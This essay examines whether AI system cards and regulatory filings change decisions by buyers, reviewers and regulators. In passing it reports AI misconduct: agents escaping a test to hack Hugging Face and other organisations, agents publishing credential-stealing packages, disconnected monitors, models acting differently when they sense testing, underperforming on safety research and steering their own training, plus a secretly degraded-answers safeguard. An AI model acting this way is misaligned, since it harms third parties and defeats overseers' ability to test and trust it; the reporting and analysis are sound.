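Interviews can reveal things that download counts don't, but their samples are small. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed much of this work in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit in Washington. They covered 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 papers with empirical findings, and concluded that direct evidence linking documents to better AI governance was limited. By their classification, only seven of the papers examined how practitioners work in their workplaces. Most of the others were lab studies or analyses of published documents.

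Many AI practitioners skim the existing documentation and then ask for clarification in a meeting. User experience designers often prefer to talk directly to the data scientists. Someone who has skimmed a card can ask a better question, but much of the document's benefit then depends on having someone to ask.

One lab study in the review comes close to testing whether documents change decisions, although it concerned documentation of datasets rather than models. Practitioners who had the documentation were more likely to raise an ethical concern without prompting. Those who lacked it often recognized similar concerns once the researcher asked. The documentation helped people notice problems sooner, but both groups had trouble working out what to do about them.

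In an older study, *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed 10 experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics a model card for a small model that labels text as positive or negative. All 10 said the amount of text made it difficult to skim and understand the model quickly. They also all doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand the card or know how to act on it. One said that some people open documentation only after they run into trouble, and wondered "how many people are going to read through all this in advance".

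Crisan and colleagues then built an interactive version of the card that let readers type their own sentences and see how the model classified them. They tested it with 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree in the subject. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 found it helpful to add their own examples.

One expert in the interviews also thought at first that the model did well on a particular group of people, then revised that judgement after noticing how few examples the test contained. Cards are supposed to make such corrections possible, but this one depended on a single number that a hurried reader could easily miss. The participants were also in a paid session with a researcher who had asked them to examine the card, so the study shows what people can get from a card when they look at it but provides very little evidence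 about how often they do.

More recent interviews suggest that readers want to see how a model did on the separate tasks within a benchmark. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy specialists between February and April 2026 (the abstract says 10). Ten of the 12 raised or discussed the problem that a single benchmark score hides differences between tasks. For example, a company that wants a model to write Python needs the Python result, because an average over several programming languages could be misleading.

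Different readers also needed different fields, so Reuel and colleagues built a website with separate views of the same results for researchers and policy readers. They used their interviews to help design the site and did not observe anyone making a purchase.

Researchers have also studied the people who write the documents. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners about putting documentation into practice, and *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) asked developers of generative AI how they document their models on open platforms. Some of those developers also build on other people's models, but the interviews were about what they write. A study of how 20 companies choose a frontier model, including which documents they open and what they do next, would be more useful for this question than another survey of section headings.

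### What buyers ask for

Buyers can influence what vendors document even if they never read the documents closely. Winecoff and Bogen found that organizations typically don't prioritize documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. A large customer's request can therefore lead a vendor to write a document that other people use.

The US government is one such customer. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 has federal agencies ask vendors of large language models for documents such as model or system cards. This gives a card a definite place in a purchase, which is more than most cards have had. But collecting a card and using it are different things. Take an invented agency with three bidders:

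*If all three send a card and an official ticks three boxes, the cards have not helped the agency choose.*
*If the official reads that one model often obeys instructions hidden in web pages, and the agency then blocks it from browsing, the card has changed how the agency deploys the model.*

An outsider can't tell whether a buyer used a document to make a decision or only collected it, because the vendor sends the same file either way. So while a procurement rule is good evidence that vendors will produce documents, it is weak evidence that anyone's decision depends on them.

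Company reviews of vendors raise the same difficulty. The clearest decision Winecoff and Bogen describe is the legal or compliance decision about whether an organization may use a dataset or model at all. If a document discloses at the start that training data contains restricted personal information, a team can avoid building a model it may later have to abandon. The document has to be correct, though, and some public documentation gives the wrong license. A customer of a closed model would normally settle such questions through the contract and terms of service, so a system card adds less on this point than a card for an open model does.

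Hospitals may decide not to buy an AI tool because it lacks documentation. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European clinical network, reports that clinicians lack the structured training, time and relevant information from manufacturers to check AI tools themselves. It recommends something like the leaflet that comes with a medicine, and warns that users may otherwise refuse AI applications for fear of liability. Model cards were not yet in wide use there. The study concerns clinical software, which is mostly very different from a general-purpose chatbot, but other cautious buyers probably share the concern about liability. Documentation can help them approve a purchase and defend the decision later.

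In the EU, companies that build on a general-purpose model are entitled to the information in Annex XII, and they can ask signatories of the Code of Practice for more. It is unclear how often they ask. The number of requests would help indicate how often builders use this information to make decisions, because a company that sends its supplier a specific question probably needs the answer to make one.

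A low number would be harder to interpret. Builders might find the standard information sufficient, not know they have a right to request more, or prefer to test the model themselves. A small company may also hesitate to spend time on a formal request when it can switch to another model in an afternoon.

### How far this carries over to closed frontier models

The Hugging Face results probably overstate how much a frontier system card affects the number of users. On Hugging Face, the card appears on the model's landing page (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*), so a visitor who finds it blank may not know what the model does or how to run it. A system card is a separate document. Customers can hear about Claude or GPT, sign up, read the programming instructions and start using the model without opening the card.

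Liang and colleagues added about 600 words where there had been almost none. The average system card in the collection described earlier has about 30,700 words, some 50 times as many. The first page about an unknown model is likely to help a user far more than the two-hundredth page about a famous one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer should add another chapter.

Customers of a closed model can also learn what it can do by trying it on their own work for a few dollars. They have good reason to, since earlier research that Chae and colleagues cite found a gap between the performance providers claimed and what others got in independent deployments. Customers can look up results from other organizations too. Only 27 of the 213 GPT-5 results that Reuel and colleagues collected came from OpenAI itself, although the data drew partly on public leaderboards, which naturally overrepresent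 outside testers' results.

Buyers can't simply rely on those outside results instead. On one mathematics test, different organizations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Across all the models in the collection, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so a buyer usually can't check a score against a second source. A buyer who wants to know whether a model can summarize contracts will learn more from trying it on 50 contracts than from either kind of score.

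A trial is much less useful for finding failures that are rare or take skill to provoke. Bank B could feed a model ordinary customer questions for a month and see no leak, then lose data to the first competent attacker. The developer has usually run attacks that most customers couldn't design, sometimes on versions of the model that no customer can access. If system cards change purchases or deployments at all, they most likely do so through what they report about these failures, and they probably affect decisions about safeguards more than the choice of vendor. A bank that has already chosen a model can still add a filter or keep the model away from its customer database.

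Some of the findings apply more directly to frontier models. If experts struggled to skim a short card for a model with one task, an application builder is unlikely to do better with a 200-page document. Practitioners who prefer to ask a colleague won't have one who trained the model. A large customer may be able to ask the developer's sales engineers, but a three-person startup will mostly have to search the document for answers.

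The evidence from small models may understate the value of frontier documents, because the stakes are different. Someone who downloads a small model for a weekend project loses little if it fails, while a bank or a hospital may put a frontier model in front of thousands of people and can afford to pay someone to read the relevant chapter properly. A handful of careful readers at such places could justify a document that nearly everyone else ignores. Those readers probably wouldn't show up in download data or in interviews with a dozen practitioners.

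Developers are in the best position to test whether the documents affect how customers deploy models. A developer could show a random half of its new business customers a one-page summary of how the model performed under attack, then count how many in each half added a filter or restricted the model's access to data. This would repeat the 2022 experiment but measure safety decisions instead of downloads, and the developer would already have much of the data it needed.

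## Do outside researchers and journalists act on what is disclosed?

Customers can benefit from a system card they haven't read if someone else reads it and passes on the important parts. Outsiders regularly do this for the big developers. In June 2026, complaints about one passage in an Anthropic system card led the company to change its product within two days. Most disclosures get a weaker response, such as a review or a forum post, and it is usually hard to find anyone who made a different decision as a result.

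### From a few close readers to everyone else

The best-known close reader is Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the cards for most major releases in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Campsie and colleagues write that these reviews are often book-length and that he is in effect reconstructing the evidence and caveats for readers. They admire the work but take the need for it as a sign that the documents have become very hard to parse.

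A book-length review is still too long for most people, so reporters and newsletter writers shorten the material again. The news item *Behold Mythos!* reduced Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 safeguards to a short passage but kept the company's warning that they are imperfect and can interfere with legitimate work. Other readers probably see only the company's own short version, such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives safety and alignment one section, after performance and science. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quoted TechCrunch, which had mentioned a recent outside report by the evaluation group METR, so Slashdot's readers learned of METR's work at third hand.

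Research organizations use the parts of a disclosure that are relevant to their own subject. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and much of the news coverage was about hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* used the model's system card to argue that policymakers should also look for signs that people could lose control of such a model. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence on the model's hacking abilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

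### What the November review covered

Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's newest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, two days after the release. The review has 37 sections, most labelled with the part of the card they discuss. Mowshowitz wrote that after so many cards, it made sense to focus on what was new. Mowshowitz gave the section on training one sentence, saying essentially that nothing meaningful had changed, and left the findings on model welfare, meaning the model's own possible interests, to the end because they contained few surprises.

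The part on biology shows what a specialist can add. Anthropic reported an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but asked what result would have reached it. Mowshowitz thinks these judgements come down to "vibes" but usually lead to good decisions.

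The main dispute was over whether Mythos 5.2 triggered what Anthropic calls Autonomy Threat Model 2, which concerns AI speeding up the development of more AI. Anthropic decided that it did not. Mowshowitz disagreed sharply, citing a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

The estimate Mowshowitz relied on came from a separate METR report, not from METR's section of the card. METR (2026) explained that it wrote the observations in that section on September 23, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. That is compatible with a large speed-up, but someone who read only METR's section of the card would have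 had older and more limited evidence than Mowshowitz did.

### A hidden safeguard, reversed in two days

In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on June 9, Anthropic disclosed that it would make Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop frontier AI, for example to build the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. The model would still answer, but the restriction would "not be visible to the user", according to the original wording, which Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quoted at length. When Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology safeguards triggered, by contrast, users saw a notice and got a weaker model.

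Someone on the discussion site Hacker News quoted the passage from Anthropic's card 52 minutes after the link went up. Jonathon Ready also highlighted it, Willison passed it on, and the press then reported on it. Critics objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, had a broader complaint and wanted the leading lab to keep its best model away from its own frontier research while letting everyone else use it.

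On June 10, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would openly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and software developers would get a reason for any flag. The company apologized to WIRED for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred no restriction. By June 11, Anthropic had rewritten the card to match. The card's list of changes records the switch, but the text now describes the visible version, apart from some context in the chapter on model welfare. Readers who want the original wording have to find an older copy or rely on people who quoted it.

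Without the card, the public would probably have learned of the safeguard much later, if at all. It affected very few requests, and a user who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the model had been deliberately weakened or had simply answered badly. A researcher could have compared Fable 5 with other models on the restricted tasks, but would have needed a reason to suspect a problem. A leak could also have revealed the safeguard. Still, Anthropic's disclosure very likely made the quick reversal possible.

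### A changed rating and an unreleased model

Readers could easily have misread the rise in Anthropic's alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in September. When the Fable 5 card was published in June, its summary gave the risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, 16 days after publication, but anyone who remembered the original version might reasonably have wondered what had changed in September.

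Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case as a chain of claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. The report also lists ways the assessment could be wrong.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also reviewed that document and discussed an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz considered whether Anthropic was holding it back because it is specialized for internal work or because releasing it would be too dangerous, for instance by speeding up other developers.

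Outsiders could not use the model, so they would have had almost no other way to learn those scores. As for the rating, the behavior in cybersecurity tests that made Anthropic less certain was already public, but only the company could reveal how that behavior had changed its judgement. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in November that the risk was still "low", so at least one reader was using the rating as a baseline. That is a useful effect, but a much smaller one than a change to a product.

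### An argument about whether the tests work

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview drew a more technical response from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Anthropic concluded in April that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. It argued in part that if the model had been coherently misaligned, the assessment would probably have detected it. Redwood examined whether the assessment was reliable enough to support that argument.

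How reassuring a clean test result is depends heavily on how good the tests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only half, it lowers the chance to about 5%. A company can't use the clean result to show how good its tests are, so it needs separate evidence, such as deliberately training a misaligned model and checking whether the tests catch it.

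Redwood Research also argued that getting these assessments right was not yet critical, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The post therefore seems meant more to prepare for later models than to get this one withdrawn.

Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic clarified several passages, including one to specify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. That difference is substantial for anyone judging how well the company could catch a misbehaving model. Anthropic credits no one in its list of changes with noticing the problem, so an outside reader or the company's own staff may have found it. Either way, few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, and they could hardly have examined the company's safety argument if it had stayed internal.

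### A finding that drew little response

In the November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced its behavior in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. To get these numbers, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

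cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had offered little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise have helped with, which makes it look safer than it is. It might also do something reckless because nothing seems real, which makes it look worse. The 43% covers both. cheema also found the wording confusing enough that it was unclear how common the awareness was.

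On the day it appeared on the forum LessWrong, cheema's post had 2 points and no comments. That is a very early count, and Anthropic's staff may have read the post without replying. In June, by contrast, the hidden safeguard led to an apology, though it affected only 3 requests in 10,000. The awareness figure affects how far readers can trust the whole alignment assessment, and outsiders couldn't have measured it themselves because they have no access to the model's internal activity. One likely reason for the difference in response is that customers can quickly understand the safeguard and feel cheated by it, while the problem with the 43% takes much longer to explain and harms nobody in particular.

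### Are a few expert readers enough?

A model card can be worth publishing even if almost nobody reads it. Suppose a card contains one serious error, and each expert who reads it has a 20% chance of noticing. If ten experts read it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. That person can then report the error publicly, and others can learn about it without reading the card. A company that expects such readers also has a reason to check its claims before release.

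Specialists can also compare models across developers, which a buyer reading one card has no reason to do. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) compared reported behavior in models from three developers, including GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research and Fable 5.2's attempts to steer its own training. It argued that when these models showed signs of scheming, their stated reasons were often well-meaning. Whether or not it is right, the argument depends on bad behavior by several developers' models being on the public record.

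The 89% figure assumes that reviewers work independently, but real reviewers read each other and tend to start with whatever is new. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz left out the card's chapters on cybersecurity and capabilities, planning to cover cybersecurity elsewhere. That is sensible for one person with limited time, but if all ten experts skip the same chapter, their chance of finding an error in it is zero. An error that a company copies from one card to the next is especially likely to survive, because each reviewer can assume that someone checked it the first time.

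Experts are also much better at finding a bad argument than a false number, because they rarely have the test transcripts and depend on what the company chose to reveal. In the same review, Mowshowitz assumed that what Anthropic reported was legitimate and left the question of whether the company was lying for another post. In the November dispute over AI research, Mowshowitz had stronger evidence only because the company had let METR look inside.

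Outside reviewers also have little time. Campsie and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in a single week around the start of September. In *AI #197* (December 3, 2026), Mowshowitz was back from a vacation and still behind. If many people rely on one reviewer, there is a gap in public scrutiny when that person is away.

Outside evaluators with special access also have little time. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests and based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

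### The penalty for being candid

Reviewers can only criticize what they can see, so a company that reveals more gives them more to attack. Take two invented companies:

*Company C writes in its system card that it secretly weakens some of its model's answers. Reporters call, customers complain and the company apologizes.*
*Company D does the same thing and leaves it out of the card. Nobody calls.*

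A manager who watches both cases could easily conclude that silence is safer. Anthropic was in Company C's position in June. cheema's criticism had a milder version of the same problem, because it targeted a company that had, as cheema acknowledged, made a concerted effort to measure awareness of testing. A developer that published no such figure would have given cheema nothing to analyze.

How much this discourages disclosure is hard to measure. Anthropic kept publishing detailed cards after June, and the November card included an unflattering rise in test awareness, so one bad week clearly did not end the company's candor. But the later cards are weak evidence that nothing was lost, because outsiders can't see what managers or lawyers cut from a draft.

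It would be better to put the same pressure on other companies than to go easier on the candid ones, because the June complaints did some good. When one company admits to a problem, a reviewer can ask each of its rivals whether they have it too, and publish the names of those that don't answer. This takes more work than reviewing one card at a time. It would help most with tests that a rival never mentions, because a review that follows the card's own sections will tend to miss them.

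## What do regulators do with the reports they receive?

So far, regulators have used companies' documents mostly after something went wrong. In principle, they can use a filing to spot a danger before it does harm, hold a company to its own statements, or work out what happened after an incident. By early December 2026, the European Commission was examining replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside systems, and it had followed up with companies that failed to publish a required document. There was no public case of a regulator first discovering a danger by reading a filing.

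### Who reads a Model Report?

Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice send their Model Reports to the AI Office. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that requires Model Reports.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, who told the European Parliament that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people in July.

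Even 36 people could read every report. If 15 companies, the most the Code's drafters expected, each sent six reports or updates a year, there would be 90 documents, or two and a half per person. Verifying the reports is much harder. METR had 10 business days with one Anthropic model and managed only a few tests.

Until this summer, the Office also struggled to get access to some models. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Without access, a regulator can't test a report's claim that a safeguard works by trying to break it.

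The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* reports that the Office relied mainly on informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies in its first year and plans to use formal powers where those fall short. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and so saw this at first hand, described the approach before August as very cooperative. Some Model Reports may therefore have led to questions or better safeguards that neither side announced. The Commission does not appear to have published how many Model Reports it has received or what it thought of any of them.

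### What the AI Office can do next

Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to compel answers. It starts with a "simple" request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores that request, the Commission can send another and fine the company for not answering. The Commission can also evaluate the model, order specific measures or restrict sales in the EU. The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

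Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on August 10 covers practical matters, including how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

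The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they went to only some developers of the most advanced models because the Commission already had a close dialogue with others. She wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Code already asks for much of this in a Model Report, so either the reports left gaps or the Office wanted answers it could enforce.

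It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. This is the clearest example so far of the EU holding companies to a documentation duty. A missing document is also the easiest kind of failure to catch, because regulators can spot it without evaluating any content.

### What prompted the questions about escaped agents?

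In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

The Commission seems to have known earlier. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on July 31 that both companies had informed it privately before the incidents became public. This is a reposted news story, so it is a fairly weak source. The official's account and Benifei's can both be true, because Benifei sits in Parliament, not the Commission. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI also reported the Hugging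 Face break-in to the AI Office under the AI Act.

Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026) of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the only known case of the Office finding a frontier developer's safety documents inadequate, and the account does not identify the documents.

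The Commission's questions probably drew on private notices and voluntary documents as well as public posts, but no public evidence connects them to a Model Report. A Model Report is due only when a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it may never have had a report.

OpenAI could not have reported the escape in time anyway. According to a letter from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), it realized that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. The letter also cites press reports of earlier warning signs, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. A candid filing about those tests might have alerted a regulator, but only if OpenAI had seen their importance at the time.

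Accounts differ on when the Commission asked its questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October, but Virkkunen's October speeches covered much the same topics as the August requests. The Commission may also have sent a follow-up, since Stanciuc describes more specific questions about the break-ins and whether they affected any organization in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it was "currently assessing the replies", and formal investigations could open in December or January.

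The Commission has previously gone from reading reports to opening proceedings. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission's rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023 and how, within months, it had opened a case against X, partly over transparency reporting. The AI cases face an extra legal hurdle because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

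### The incident OpenAI didn't report

According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI agents had also flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages in May, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI described its agents' tasks as harmless and said it couldn't confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent security researchers revealed the episode in September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

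OpenAI may not have broken the law. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI products. The definition covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

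Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Commission should interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose, which is to inform the regulator about risks it can't see. I think they are right, because otherwise the company decides what the regulator learns, and on the narrowest reading even the Hugging Face report was optional.

### One requirement in detail

An AI Office reader could also use a Model Report before anything goes wrong. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a March 2026 brief by Alan Chan for the research organization GovAI, shows how this might work for one item. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, signatories must describe how they intend a model to behave:

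- the principles it should follow
- how it should prioritize among principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse to help
- its system prompt, meaning the standing instructions it gets before a user types anything

The Code doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Chan infers the level of detail from the requirement's likely purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards match the model's risks. By that reasoning, the description should include any detail that could significantly affect those risks. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons doesn't specify whether the model may give general facts about them.

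The EU AI Office could look for omissions by comparing the description with other evidence. If a company advertises a model's ability to work alone but sets out no limits on its autonomy, the Office should ask whether the omission was deliberate. Such an omission is plausible, since an earlier version of Anthropic's published principles for Claude had nothing on autonomy. Asking could expose a danger in time to add a limit.

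The Office could also compare the system prompt in a company's report with versions that outsiders have extracted from the product, to check that the report is accurate. Chan thinks a company should submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model. The prompt for Grok 4's chat product had a rule about political questions that was missing from the version for software developers.

After an incident, the same description would help investigators tell whether a model had ignored its instructions or had none on that point, which affects what needs to be fixed.

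OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, which Chan calculates could produce over 800 conflicts between pairs. (Thirty principles make 435 pairs, or 870 if order matters.) Describing them all would be a large burden, so Chan would require descriptions only of those that could significantly affect the model's risks.

The brief is one researcher's interpretation, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has adopted it. But most of the checks take little effort, because they involve comparing documents and need no access to the model. These checks can't show whether the model does what the company intends. For example, a flawless description of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed the hole in OpenAI's test environment.

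### California: a complaint built on public documents

The best-known attempt to hold a frontier developer to its own statements came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place.

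OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. In the model's system card, it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had shown no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it could not measure it definitively.

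OpenAI's interpretation would be more convincing if the company had put it in the framework before the release. Outsiders get little reassurance when a company explains a rule in the same document that reports its compliance with that rule. If the complaint succeeded, though, other companies might write vaguer frameworks that are harder to violate.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Midas Project used only public information, so the case shows that outsiders can use these documents to accuse a company of breaking the law. It is unclear what the state did about the accusation, because the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

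### California's confidential filings

Large developers send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

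Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" developers' incident reports, but the sentence requiring this does not mention the quarterly summaries, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. An incident report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, notes that nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

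Cal OES can pass incident reports to federal authorities and to others in state government, including lawmakers, but SB 53 doesn't authorize it to share the internal-use summaries, according to LawAI. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, may therefore have to rely on general investigative powers to see the summaries.

The public can't yet tell how many reports Cal OES has received. The agency will publish anonymized annual summaries of incidents starting in 2027, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

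The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's reporting rules. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A California executive order has since directed state agencies to recommend amendments that would cover such cases, and OpenAI now supports a tougher law. LawAI wants to let Cal OES compel records and testimony, and to replace the quarterly summaries with fuller risk reports.

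Other states had to work from public information. The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI on August 3, citing press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's own post. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about earlier intrusions and staff concerns, and to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it had proper controls. The letter suggests that after a serious incident, investigators will want far more than a filing. A good filing would still help them, because it would record what the company believed before it had a reason to defend itself.

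### New York's office and the White House's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has had to file anything under it yet. The most visible preparation has been the March 2026 rewrite that aligned the law with California's. When Governor Hochul signed the original bill, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

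The New York office will have more freedom than Cal OES to share internal-use summaries and more say over how often it receives them. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning companies about confidential filings. That experience does not guarantee that the department can hire people who understand AI evaluations.

Outside auditors will be another new group of readers. In December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment comes from a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

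An auditor with enough access could check the numbers in a system card against the test transcripts, which newsletter writers can't do and regulators rarely have time for. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and an undemanding one would be convenient for it. The timing is also awkward because minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If the auditors report only to management, the documents may improve without the public or a regulator learning what the auditors found.

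### Does it matter that outsiders can't see the filings?

The argument for confidential filings is that a company can disclose more in them. It can describe a weakness in its security without telling attackers where to look. It can also avoid the kind of backlash Anthropic faced in June for being candid about its hidden safeguard, because a regulator can ask about a problem privately. The early private notices about the July incidents suggest that companies sometimes tell regulators things before they tell everyone else.

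The argument against sending reports to regulators is that outsiders can't tell whether the regulator reads them. Even the Parliament's lead on AI apparently didn't know that the Commission was already aware of the Hugging Face break-in. An unread report is arguably worse than none, because it takes staff time to write and lets the public assume that someone is checking.

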